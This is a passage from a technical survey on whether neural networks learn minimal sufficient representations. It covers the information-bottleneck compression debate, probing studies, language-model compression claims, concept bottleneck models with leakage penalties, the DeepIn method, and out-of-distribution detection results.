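so the sample must be large compared with |T| × |X|. Estimating the full joint distribution takes a sample that is large compared with |X| × |Y|. The bottleneck therefore needs less data when there are far fewer codes than values of Y, as when one groups documents by the thousands of words they contain. For a binary label this comparison gives no advantage.

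They also bound the error in terms of I(X;T), with constants that depend on how common each input and label is. The bound shrinks as T depends less on X, and it is zero for a constant encoder. This is a reason to compress even when storage doesn't matter, because a compressed representation has less room to fit noise. Nikolaou cites a later result by Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), which bounds a network's generalisation gap using I(X;T|Y), among other terms. In the six-input example, I(X;T|Y) is 1.23 bits for S and 2.23 bits for T = X.

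These bounds limit the error in mutual information, but they do not guarantee that the solver finds the right cells, because an encoder that splits a cell has the same true I(T;Y) as one that keeps it whole.

### Testing on new observations

Observations that the solver has not used can show whether a representation is missing information. Huang tested this on the sequence with the redundant symbol, using one lookup table that predicted the next symbol from the current code and another that used both the current and previous codes. If the current code is sufficient, adding the previous one should not improve the prediction. Huang generated five sequences of 120,000 symbols, fitted the tables on the first 70% of each, and measured the squared error on the rest.

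When the code was only the last symbol, adding the previous code reduced the error by 0.114 because it restored the missing symbol. Adding it raised the error by about 0.000007 when the code was the last two symbols (four codes), and by about 0.00004 when it was the last three (eight codes). Huang attributes these increases to finite-sample variation. The test therefore detects a code that has lost needed information, but it cannot identify the minimal representation, since both the four-code and eight-code versions pass.

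Redundant codes slightly increase prediction error on new data, because each code's probabilities are estimated from fewer observations. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, measured this effect in a problem with ten equally likely cells, where the probability that Y = 1 ranges from 0.05 to 0.95. One representation recorded only the cell, and another also recorded an irrelevant variable with seven values, giving 70 codes. With the true probabilities, both have a prediction error of 0.5038 nats. With probabilities estimated from 10,000 observations, their errors on new data were 0.5043 and 0.5073 nats, respectively.

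The bias formula predicts that estimated probabilities do worse on new data by about N(K − 1)/(2M) nats, which is 0.0005 for ten codes and 0.0035 for 70. These values match the results above, though partly by luck, because repeated runs varied by about 0.0025. Prediction tests are a poor way to find over-splitting because the effect is so small. With a million observations, the 60 redundant codes would raise the error by only about 0.00003 nats. A more direct test is to merge codes with similar predictions and check whether the error on new data stays the same.

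## Whether trained neural networks hold minimal sufficient representations

Developers train most neural networks to predict well, with no penalty on the information they keep about the input. Such a network might still learn a minimal sufficient representation if ordinary training discards irrelevant information.

Good predictions are evidence of sufficiency. As with the variational bottleneck, a network's average error exceeds the lowest possible error by the information about Y that its representation T has lost plus the error of the layers that turn T into a prediction. Neither term can be negative, so a network with nearly the lowest possible error must have a nearly sufficient T. But a full copy of X is also sufficient, so low error is no evidence of minimality. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) separates the two sources of error in transformers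 in a similar way.

### The compression-phase dispute

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, claimed that ordinary training produces approximate minimal sufficient statistics. Their artificial task had 12 binary inputs, representing 12 points on a sphere, and a label that depended only on features of the input pattern that rotation leaves unchanged. The 4,096 possible patterns therefore fall into 64 groups, which form a minimal sufficient partition for rules of this type. The labels were slightly noisy, with I(X;Y) at about 0.99 bits.

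Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained networks with up to seven hidden layers and plotted I(X;T) against I(T;Y) for every layer during training. In this plot, the *information plane*, the layers moved in two phases. Their information about the label rose for a few hundred passes through the data, and then their information about the input fell for thousands of passes. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the fall to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of examples. They believed that this compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting. They also reported that the trained layers lay on or very close to the information curve.

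Even in their own experiments, compression did not always help. When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase significantly reduced the layers' information about the label.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, concluded that it is not true in general that training has two phases, that compression causes good generalisation, or that random batches cause compression. Whether compression appeared depended on the activation function, which each neuron applies to its total input. Saturating functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, whose outputs level off for large inputs, produced compression. The more common ReLU, which returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, did not. In the journal version, they reproduced the original findings with full-batch gradient descent, which has no random batches.

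A single neuron is enough to explain the difference. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby estimated information by dividing each neuron's output range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins. Suppose a neuron multiplies its input by a weight w, and the input takes eight equally likely values, −3.5, −2.5 and so on up to 3.5. The table shows how many bits of information the output has about the input, calculated exactly and after binning with the same bin width.

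| Weight w | Tanh, binned | Tanh, exact | ReLU, binned | ReLU, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 3 | 1.55 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

When a tanh neuron's weight is small, all its outputs fall in the bins next to zero, and when the weight is large, they all fall in the two outermost bins. Weights usually grow during training, so the neuron's binned information first rises and then falls, although the neuron never maps two different inputs to the same output. A ReLU neuron maps all negative inputs to zero, but its binned information only rises.

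Later work has not found a universal pattern. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Marylou Gabrié and colleagues found in 2019 that ReLU networks can compress if the task contains both relevant and irrelevant information, and a 2023 analysis found both phases in VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier. *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) cites Schiemer and Ye, who argue that compression appears only with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

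The journal version of Saxe and colleagues' paper contains the result most relevant to minimality. When only part of the input mattered for the task, the hidden layers compressed the irrelevant part while fitting the labels, not in a separate phase. Their total information about the input could keep rising throughout. This is possible because I(X;T) is the sum of relevant information, I(S;T), and surplus information, I(X;T|S), and a network can gain relevant information faster than it loses surplus information. The information plane shows only the sum, so whether I(X;T) rises or falls does not establish whether the representation is getting closer to S.

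### Information in a deterministic network

An ordinary trained network always gives the same activations for the same input, so H(T|X) is zero and I(X;T) equals H(T). If no two inputs give exactly the same activations, H(T) equals H(X). In Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's task this would be 12 bits in every layer throughout training. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) concludes that I(X;T) cannot fluctuate in a deterministic network with a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) explains that for continuous inputs the value is usually infinite, because an exact real number has unlimited digits.

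By the exact definition, such a layer is a relabelled copy of X. It is sufficient but far from minimal, because it holds 12 bits while S holds at most log₂ 64 = 6. This result is correct but has almost no practical use, because the definition treats two inputs as distinct even if their activations differ only in the tenth decimal place.

Researchers get other answers by using bins or added noise to ignore small differences, and those answers depend on the size of the bins or the noise. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* argues that the earlier binned estimates were measuring clustering, the tendency of activations for similar inputs to move close together. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), a review, agrees and calls the effect geometric compression. Clustering is worth measuring, but the review concludes that it seems neither necessary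 nor sufficient for good generalisation.

Some networks have a finite and well-defined I(X;T). In *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023) proved that dropout, which randomly perturbs activations during training, keeps the mutual information finite if its noise is continuously distributed, so no one has to choose bins. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) covers networks whose activations take only two values, and concludes that compression does not necessarily indicate better generalisation. A finite value can still be uninformative, because a layer of 100 binary neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, enough to give every image in any dataset its own code.

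### Probing for the posterior and for the input

Another approach avoids mutual information by using *probes*, small networks trained to recover some quantity from the activations of a larger, frozen network. In *When sufficiency is insufficient*, Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) used one probe to test for sufficiency and another to test for minimality. They called this method the functional information bottleneck.

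Kalburge and Lengyel's question came from neuroscience. Networks trained to estimate a quantity from noisy evidence can behave almost like ideal Bayesian observers, which track the *posterior*, a full probability distribution over the quantity given the evidence. In 2017, Orhan and Ma froze the hidden layer of a network that combined two cues, fed its output and a third cue into another network, and found that this second network combined all three cues optimally. They took this as evidence that the hidden layer represented the posterior. Kalburge and Lengyel pointed out that a hidden layer that merely copied its input would pass the same test, because the input is always a sufficient statistic of itself.

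In the cue-combination task, the input was the activity of two groups of 50 simulated neurons, and the network had to estimate the stimulus. Each neuron fired most for one preferred stimulus, and the overall firing rate of each group varied randomly from trial to trial. If the neurons' response curves have the same width σ, have no baseline rate and cover the stimulus range evenly, the posterior is a bell curve centred on the average preferred stimulus of all the spikes, with variance σ²/N for N spikes. The minimal sufficient statistic for the 100 spike counts is therefore just two numbers, this average and N.

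Kalburge and Lengyel trained one probe to recover the posterior from the network's 200 hidden units and another to reconstruct the input from them. As benchmarks, they used a "copycat" network that passed its input through unchanged and a layer constructed to encode only the posterior. The probe recovered the posterior well from the trained networks, but these networks had compressed the input no more than the copycat had. The same was true when the two groups responded to different stimuli and the network had to estimate their sum.

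Networks trained on a few low firing rates and tested on higher ones were the exception. They held the posterior at first, then gradually lost information until they estimated the mean correctly but behaved as if the uncertainty were constant. The training objective may explain this, since squared error rewards a correct mean but does not directly reward keeping the width of the posterior.

They also trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, to track a hidden quantity from 40 noisy measurements. The ideal method, the Kalman filter, keeps a running estimate and its uncertainty. The trained networks tracked the quantity accurately, but the probe recovered the posterior considerably less well from them than from either benchmark. The networks discarded some old measurements, though less thoroughly than the Kalman filter. Reducing the hidden layer from 13 units to 5 did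 not produce a minimal code.

These networks' representations are not minimal, since a probe can reconstruct the input from them. A failed probe would have been less conclusive evidence of minimality, because the probe itself might have been too weak. The networks were small and had no noise or pressure to compress, so the result may not hold for larger ones. It does show that a network can behave near-optimally while its representation mostly reformats the input.

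Kalburge and Lengyel also consider a weaker kind of minimality, in which a layer may keep surplus information but still holds the posterior in a few directions that a linear readout can isolate. Using linear probes, they found this in cue combination, but they found it in the copycat too. When the task was to estimate a sum, the probes did better on the trained network than on the copycat but, relative to a nonlinear probe, no better than before training. They found little sign of this weaker minimality in the tracking task.

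### Language models and the "optimal" line

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, claimed that training a language model compresses its training data almost optimally. They studied OLMo2, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training.

A model with billions of parameters is too large for the old binning method, so Conklin and colleagues used a *soft-entropy* estimator. It rescales each activation vector to length one and divides it among 100 random reference directions, giving larger proportions to closer directions. Averaging these proportions over many words gives a distribution over the 100 directions, whose entropy is easy to compute. Repeating the calculation separately for each word or short phrase gives the entropy that remains once the input is known. Subtracting this from the first entropy gives the estimate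 of I(X;T). They estimated I(T;Y) in the same way from the text that follows, and averaged over layers.

In the model with 7 billion parameters, information about the following text rose early in training, and then information about the input fell. The 32-billion-parameter model behaved similarly, but the 1-billion-parameter model did not approach the optimum and slowly moved away from it. The pattern in the 7-billion-parameter model held with half as many reference directions and on two other sets of text.

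The "optimum" in these results is the line I(T;Y) = I(X;T), a bound that Conklin and colleagues say in a footnote is generally looser than the true information curve. They could compute the true curve only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For larger vocabularies, they assumed that the curve follows the line until it levels off. Domb showed that this happens only if Y determines S. Ordinary text does not meet this condition, because many of the same words can follow "the" and "a".

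The choice matters because a model's score is the ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T), called optimality. In the six-input example, S has a ratio of 0.22. Moving down the true curve from S toward collapse raises the ratio to nearly 0.43, even though all points on the curve are equally optimal and T keeps less and less information about Y. A model could therefore improve its score by discarding useful information. With phrases of three or four tokens as X and Y, the models' information about both fell late in training.

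The line is an upper limit only if T depends on X alone, but a language model's activations depend on all the preceding text. If X is just the current token, T can in principle have more information about the next token than about X.

Across 47 open models, the ratio correlated with average performance on six benchmarks (r = 0.52). Information about the input alone correlated negatively with performance (r = −0.38), and information about the output hardly correlated at all (r = 0.08). These correlations describe what better models have in common, but they do not show that the models are near S. Showing that would require knowing how much of the available information about Y the models keep.

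### What the last layers keep

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, looked for specific information that models keep beyond what a task requires. They asked three vision-language models whether a certain object was in a picture of several objects, with a one-word reply. The answer needs one bit, far less than the image contains. They then trained linear probes to recover other facts about the image from the hidden layers and from the *logits*, the scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next token.

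The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on computer-generated scenes. The first two columns give probe accuracy for the object in the question, and the last gives the average error in counting the other objects.

| Source of the probe's input | Colour | Size | Error in count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Best hidden layer | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Top 2 logits | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
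| One logit per layer of the model (30–40) | 0.84 | 0.73 | 1.51 |
| Fifteen times as many logits | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

The top two logits, which belong to "Yes" and "No", contained little information beyond what affected the answer, such as how blurred the image was. Probes on about 30 to 40 logits recovered the object's colour almost as well as probes on the hidden layers. Probes also recovered attributes that the question had not mentioned. Some commercial services show users the top 20 logits, and probes on these alone still recovered colour 37–48% of the time. Fedzechkina and colleagues see this as a privacy risk, because a model's output scores can reveal details that are not in its one-word answer.

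Whether this information counts as surplus depends on Y. If Y is the correct answer to the question, the object's size is irrelevant and the last layer is not minimal. If Y is instead the next token drawn from the model's own probabilities, S includes even the tiny probabilities, and therefore the details in the lower logits. Fedzechkina and colleagues leave open what the right target is for a general-purpose model, since it may have to answer a follow-up question about the same image.

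### The next token and the whole future

The same question arises for any model of sequences. For example, a process might repeat 0, 1 and then a random symbol, forever. An observer who doesn't know the current position in the cycle can only assign probabilities to the three positions. These probabilities are the observer's *belief state*.

| Symbols seen | Probability that the next symbol is 0 | Probability that the one after is 0 |
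|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

All three histories belong to one cell when predicting only the next symbol, but each needs its own cell when predicting the next two. In general, histories that give the same distribution over the whole future also give the same distribution over the next symbol, so each cell for the whole future lies within a single cell for the next symbol. A representation that is minimal for the whole future can therefore contain more information than is needed to predict the next symbol, and one that is minimal for the next symbol can be insufficient for predicting the whole future.

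In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked which of these a small transformer learns. They trained transformers to predict the next symbol of simple random processes, then used linear regression to predict the correct belief state from the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to. For a process with three hidden states, the belief states form a fractal inside a triangle, and the regression recovered its shape from a 64-dimensional residual stream. The regression also worked on held-out data and failed, as it should, when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs.

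The more informative test used the random-random-XOR process from the earlier recovery tests, where many belief states have the same next-symbol prediction. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between the recovered belief states with the true distances and found an R² of 0.95, while the distances between next-symbol predictions gave an R² of only 0.31. So the networks distinguished histories whose differences affect only later symbols, even though the training objective scored each next-symbol prediction separately. Training can favor preserving these distinctions because they may be needed several symbols later.

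The regression recovered all of this structure only when it used all the layers together. It did poorly on the final layer, which only has to predict the next symbol. This suggests that the final layer is closer to the coarser statistic, although a failed linear regression does not prove that the information is gone.

These experiments show that networks hold a sufficient state in a form that is easy to read, but they don't test minimality. The regression for the three-state process uses two of the 64 dimensions, and the other 62 could contain a complete copy of the recent symbols. Shai and colleagues also caution that they did not test whether the network uses these states to update its beliefs.

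Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Transformers learn factored representations* by counting the total dimensions the activations occupy. They combined five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, and merged their outputs into a single symbol, so the transformer saw one of 432 symbols with nothing to indicate the five separate processes. Tracking the combined state in full takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations. Larger networks with room for all 242 gave similar results.

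This limits how much of the variance can come from surplus information, which the regression alone cannot do. But the remaining 5% of the variance could still distinguish many inputs, and a representation with few dimensions can still hold a lot of information. The choice between 10 and 242 dimensions does not affect minimality, because for independent processes either version can be computed from the other, so both correspond to the same cells of S. The experiment tested how networks arrange a statistic, and it showed a strong preference for the compact arrangement.

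That preference can lead the networks to lose information. In a variant, they replaced the symbol with a random one some of the time, which makes the observer's beliefs about the five processes depend on one another, so ten dimensions are no longer enough to predict optimally. The networks' representations still fell to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, so they were not sufficient early in training. With high noise, the networks added dimensions only later, as further training reduced the error.

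Experiments on these processes also could not show whether a network tends to represent what predicts the next symbol or what predicts the whole future, because in each process the next-symbol prediction already determines the belief state.

### Why a unique answer appeals to interpreters

Two networks can make identical predictions with completely different weights, which makes it hard to understand networks from the inside. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued for this reason that interpreting single neurons can be meaningless. The minimal sufficient statistic avoids the problem because it depends only on p(y|x). Any two networks with a minimal sufficient representation of the same target must group the inputs in the same way, whatever their architecture, and can differ only in how they label the groups. If networks did converge on this statistic, researchers could look for a definite structure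 and compare it across models.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proposed a related idea for concepts. They asked when one agent can be sure that its internal concept translates into another agent's, given that the two agree in their predictions about the world. Suppose that the world has two observable parts, X₁ and X₂. A *natural latent* is a variable that satisfies two conditions:

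- *Mediation*: given the variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- *Redundancy*: either part alone is enough to determine the variable.

Their example is a gas in equilibrium, where X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two distant regions. Either region is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, one region's details give no further information about the other's.

They proved that any variable that satisfies mediation determines every variable that satisfies redundancy. Intuitively, if a fact can be learned from each part alone, the two parts share it, and everything they share must pass through the mediator. A natural latent is therefore a function of every other mediator, which makes it the smallest one, and any two natural latents are relabellings of each other. They also proved the converse, that only a natural latent guarantees translation into every other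 agent's mediator. Both results have approximate versions.

If X and Y have a natural latent, it is the minimal sufficient statistic S. Redundancy makes the latent a function of X, and mediation makes it sufficient for Y. It is also a function of every other sufficient statistic, because each of those is a mediator too. But redundancy also requires Y to determine S, which is the same condition under which the information curve rises along a straight diagonal. The six-input example does not meet this condition, because both values of Y are possible in every cell. Although S always exists, an exact natural latent exists only in special cases, and Wentworth and Lorell say that the interesting cases are usually approximate.

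S is attractive because it is unique, but the approximate minimal statistics from a bottleneck may not be. In the six-input example with only two codes, merging the middle cell with either neighbour was equally good. Two networks that compress slightly beyond S could therefore group the inputs differently and be equally good.

Even an exact and unique partition may not make sense to people. Each cell groups inputs that share a prediction, and those inputs may have nothing else in common. If Y is whether a borrower repays a loan, a young doctor with large debts and a retired farmer with a small pension could fall into one cell, and no ordinary word describes that group. In other problems there are too many cells to name. The fractal that Shai and colleagues recovered has a separate point for each belief state, and longer histories keep adding more points.

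The partition also does not determine how a network arranges the codes in its activations. A network could scatter the cells at random and still hold exactly S. In the random-random-XOR experiment, the trained networks represented the belief states in a simple linear arrangement, but sufficiency does not require this. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the same process perfectly without arranging its belief states that way.

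## Training networks to keep only what a concept or task needs

Ordinary training often leaves surplus information in a network, so some researchers add a penalty to remove it, usually to make the network easier to interpret. If one part of a network contains a single named concept and nothing else, a person can read or change that concept's value without side effects.

### Concept bottleneck models

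Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. These models have a layer with one unit for each concept that people have chosen, and they predict the label from that layer alone. To identify a bird, a model might estimate whether the wings are black and whether the beak is hooked, then predict the species from those estimates. The training data must therefore include the right answer for each concept as well as the species. If the model gets the beak wrong, a person can overwrite that unit, which researchers call an intervention, and the model then recalculates the species.

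In a concept bottleneck model, each unit T is trained to predict its concept C, so T must be sufficient for C. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that nothing requires T to be minimal, and that a unit could in principle encode the whole image. For example, the unit for black wings might give 0.93 for crows and 0.97 for ravens. Both values mean "yes", but the rest of the model can use the difference to tell the birds apart, which is called leakage. A person would misread the higher value as greater certainty about the wings, and an intervention that sets the unit to a standard "yes" would also erase the clue about the species.

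Leakage lowers the label error whenever the concepts do not determine the label, so training encourages it. Some models round each concept to yes or no before predicting the label, which limits each concept to two codes. Rounding keeps leaked information out of the prediction, but the units can still contain it.

### Removing everything except the concept

Almudévar and colleagues penalise I(X;T|C), the information a unit has about the image beyond its concept. They give each yes-or-no concept two fixed target values, 3 for yes and −3 for no. The network computes a mean for the unit and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The penalty is half the squared distance between the mean and the target, in nats. If the mean always equals the target, the unit reveals only the concept. Like the compression term in the variational bottleneck, the penalty is an upper bound on the information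 it limits. For example, if crows and ravens both have the concept, but crows have a mean of 2 and ravens a mean of 4, the penalty is 0.5 nats, while the unit carries about 0.34 nats of information about which of the two birds it is.

The full training loss is

label error + w × concept error + (1/β) × penalty,

added up over the concepts, where w is the weight on the concept error. (Almudévar and colleagues write γ for 1/β.) Because T is computed from X alone, I(X;T|C) equals I(X;T) − I(T;C). For one unit, the concept error and the penalty together are then equivalent to

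I(X;T) − (1 + wβ) I(T;C).

This is the ordinary bottleneck objective with a trade-off parameter that is always above 1. When the image determines the concept, the exact solution for any such value is the concept itself, so in theory even a very strong penalty never forces a unit to drop its concept.

The label error complicates this because leakage can reduce it. Each extra nat of information about the image can lower the label error by at most one nat but adds 1/β nats to the penalty, so leakage can lower the total loss only if β is above 1.

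To measure leakage, the researchers withheld some of the factors that determine the label. In MPI3D, a set of images with seven controlled factors, the label was the object's shape, and the concept list left out horizontal position. They trained one classifier to predict the missing factor from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the concepts and the units. Leakage is the drop in uncertainty from the first classifier to the second, as a percentage of the factor's entropy. The table shows leakage followed by label accuracy, both in percent.

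| Model | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | Birds (CUB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0 / 100 | 45.5 / 100 | 19.8 / 72.1 | 3.8 / 77.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1 / 99.9 | 18.1 / 100 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 3.8 / 77.6 |
| With weak penalty | 10.7 / 92.7 | 2.5 / 100 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 3.4 / 78.3 |
| With medium penalty | 6.7 / 46.0 | 0.2 / 32.2 | 18.1 / 70.8 | 2.8 / 77.4 |
| With strong penalty | 0.0 / 24.9 | 0.0 / 30.1 | 17.6 / 70.5 | 2.4 / 73.5 |

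On the two artificial datasets, β was set to 1, 0.33 and 0.2, and accuracy dropped once β fell below 1, as the argument above predicts. Some leakage remained on MPI3D at 0.33, so training had probably not reached the optimum. The low accuracy under a strong penalty is the accuracy that the concepts alone allow, since models that round their concepts reached only 24.2% on MPI3D.

However, the leakage figures can be too low. On Shapes3D, the network with a weak penalty had perfect accuracy, while the concepts alone allow only about 30%. Its units must therefore contain nearly all the information about the label that the concepts lack. The measure does not capture this leakage because it is computed for each withheld factor separately, and the label depends on the factors in combination.

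On the photographs, β was between 2 and 20, so leakage could still lower the training loss. It barely fell on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that the result depends on the capacity of the main network. Errors in the concepts may also contribute, because the units identified the CIFAR-10 concepts correctly only about 85% of the time, and a wrong prediction can itself reveal something about the image.

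The penalty worked best at removing information unrelated to the label. Concept bottleneck models kept 7.4% of the information about vertical position in MPI3D, while the penalised networks kept none at any setting. Concept accuracy hardly changed, falling from 96.3% to 95.8% on the birds under the strong penalty.

Interventions also became more reliable. Ordinary concept bottleneck models sometimes made more errors after someone corrected several concepts, while the penalised models improved steadily. The weak and medium penalties gave the best results when someone corrected only some concepts. On AwA2, a set of animal photographs with little leakage to begin with, all the methods performed about equally.

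Choosing β is harder in practice than in these tests, because nobody has labels for the unlisted factors. Almudévar and colleagues suggest using the Oracle Impurity Score, which compares how well each unit predicts the other concepts with how well the true concepts predict one another. Its rank correlation with measured leakage was between 0.66 and 0.90 across five datasets. The score detects leakage only between listed concepts, so it is a proxy for leakage from unlisted factors. The user still has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

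### Penalising all information about the input

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalise I(X;T) for the whole concept layer. In one version, an estimate of I(X;T) goes directly into the loss:

label error + concept error + (1/β) I(X;T).

The other version uses the entropy of the concept units instead, and the two performed similarly.

This penalty applies to information about the concepts as well as surplus information. A nat about a concept lowers the concept error by one nat, even if the concept is irrelevant to the label, and a leaked nat about the label lowers the label error by one nat. Training keeps both when β is above 1 and removes both when it is below 1, so no β removes label-related leakage while keeping every concept. The penalty can still remove information that helps predict neither the concepts nor the label. If β is below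 0.5, a constant layer is optimal, because each nat about X can lower the total error by at most two nats but adds more than two to the penalty.

Galliamov and colleagues applied both versions to several kinds of concept bottleneck model. The standard kind trains concepts and labels together and passes on unrounded values. Its accuracy at identifying bird species rose from 70.8% to about 72.6%, and its impurity score fell from 4.69 to 2.00. On aPY, which has 32 kinds of object, its accuracy rose from 79.7% to as much as 86.0%, close to the 86.6% of a network without concepts. Its accuracy on AwA2 hardly changed. The figures for models without the penalty come from earlier publications, but the researchers report that their own reruns were within one standard deviation of them.

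It is doubtful that compression caused the gains. In the standard model, I(X;T) was higher with the penalty than without it. Galliamov and colleagues attribute this to ordinary concept bottleneck models compressing too much and losing useful features. Their method also adds noise to the concept units, which could have improved the results in some other way. The penalty did lower I(X;T) in IntCEM, a variant with a richer representation for each concept.

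They tried six values of β from 1.1 to 10. Species accuracy stayed between 72.2% and 72.9%, and the comparison on the other datasets was also inconclusive, so they chose β = 2. The results are not sensitive to β, but they also give no evidence that the penalty controls the resolution of the representation. They did not report leakage for each value of β.

Their paper also proves that the penalty tightens a guarantee on the error on new data, provided that β is large enough. With the 4,796 training images of birds and 95% confidence, β must be at least about 550, and higher for any realistic network, so the guarantee does not apply at β = 2.

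### DeepIn: finding the number of dimensions

Concept bottleneck models need a list of concepts in advance. *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (Tan, Liu and Lin, 2026) introduces DeepIn, a framework that tries to find the smallest representation from the data, without such a list. DeepIn puts a square matrix B in front of an ordinary network g and predicts Y from g(BX). Each row of B defines a weighted sum of the input variables, so a person can read it like a linear model. If B is the identity matrix, the model is an ordinary network, so adding B does not restrict what the model can learn.

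The training loss separately penalizes the length of each row and each column of B, which pushes short ones to zero. Each zero row removes one dimension from the representation, and each zero column removes an input variable. A further penalty shrinks g to match.

DeepIn aims to find the *minimal representation dimension*, the smallest number of nonzero rows of B with which the network can approximate the true function as well as possible. This number can be larger than the dimension of the minimal sufficient statistic S. If Y depends only on x₁² + x₂² plus noise, S is a single number, but B needs two rows because no single weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ determines x₁² + x₂². DeepIn therefore looks for the smallest *linear* summary, and it limits only the number of dimensions, not the information they carry.

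By the main theorem, the probability that DeepIn finds the right number of dimensions, input variables and network weights approaches 1 as the sample grows. The theorem assumes that the true function is smooth and that the penalty weights lie within a certain range. It also requires every nonzero row, column and weight to exceed a threshold that grows with the size of the smallest adequate network, so the guarantee does not cover weak effects. The number of input variables may grow exponentially with a power of the sample size.

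If DeepIn finds the right dimension d₀, the squared error shrinks roughly as

n^(−2s/(d₀ + 2s)),

where n is the sample size and s measures smoothness. With s = 2, ten times as much data reduces the error by about 64% if d₀ is 5, but by only about 4% if it is 200.

In practice, the user determines the dimension by tuning the penalties on validation data. The user tunes the row penalty first, with the others at zero, then the column penalty, then the penalties on the network's depth and weights. During training, the algorithm sets rows and columns to zero when their length falls below a threshold.

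Tan and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 200 variables and a true dimension of 5. With uncorrelated variables, DeepIn found 4.4 dimensions on average, so in some runs it must have dropped at least one that was needed. Its prediction error was 0.156, compared with 0.356 for an ordinary network and 0.167 for a model given the correct dimension.

The results on real data were more mixed:

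| Dataset | Input variables | Dimensions found | Ordinary network | DeepIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's study (error) | 192 | 138 | 0.431 | 0.416 |
| Blog comments (error) | 280 | 11 | 0.424 | 0.363 |
| MNIST digits (accuracy) | 784 | 332 | 95.8% | 97.3% |
| FashionMNIST (accuracy) | 784 | 461 | 88.7% | 89.2% |

The blog data fit the method's purpose best, with 11 dimensions built from about 31 variables. The Alzheimer's study had only 295 samples, and the improvement over the ordinary network was much smaller than the variation between runs. The 30% error reduction that the paper highlights for that study matches the average over six other methods, excluding the ordinary network. On the digits, the method used 332 dimensions, far more than a label with 3.3 bits of entropy needs. The ordinary network in the experiments of Alemi and colleagues was also more accurate on the digits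 than either network here.

DeepIn also tests the significance of the variables it selects. In the Alzheimer's study, 14 of the 64 genes it repeatedly selected had p-values above 0.05, some close to 1, so selection alone is weak evidence that a gene matters.

### When the minimal statistic keeps too little

The minimal sufficient statistic depends on the choice of Y, and no later processing can recover what it discards. A representation that is minimal for the training task can therefore be useless for the next one. In a mild case of this problem, accuracy on MPI3D fell from 99.9% to 24.9% because the concept list omitted the horizontal position and the strong penalty removed it from the representation, even though the label depended on it.

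*Domain Feature Collapse* applies this objection to the safety problem of recognising kinds of input that a network never saw in training. For example, a hospital might train a classifier on microscope slides of colon tissue. Every training image is a slide, so the features that mark an image as a slide do not help tell one tissue from another. If someone then gives the classifier a photograph of a street, it may confidently name a tissue.

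In the formal argument, the input consists of class features, which determine the label Y, and domain features, which are independent of the class features. Inputs that differ only in domain features give the same distribution over Y, so a minimal sufficient T puts them in the same cell and has no information about the domain features. The paper calls this inevitable when all training data come from one domain.

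The conclusion is too strong, for two reasons. First, ordinary training often does not reach the minimal statistic, as the paper acknowledges. Second, the statistic is defined only for inputs that can occur under the training distribution. An encoder that is exactly minimal on colon slides could map every street photograph to a code it already uses for slides, or to a new code that would immediately reveal that the input is not a slide. The theorem shows that nothing in training favors a new code, but it does not show that the network will use an existing one.

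The experiments used 11 datasets, each from a single domain, such as satellite images or playing cards. The researchers trained networks on two thirds of the classes in each dataset, then tested whether detectors could flag images from the remaining classes and from different datasets as unfamiliar. For the colon slides, the table gives the percentage of familiar images that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

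| Detector | Unseen tissue classes | Other kinds of image |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network's confidence in its answer | 59.1 | 53.0 |
| Distance to training images, trained network | 40.0 | 13.2 |
| Distance to training images, general network | 67.4 | 0.0 |
| General network as a filter, then trained network | 41.5 | 0.2 |

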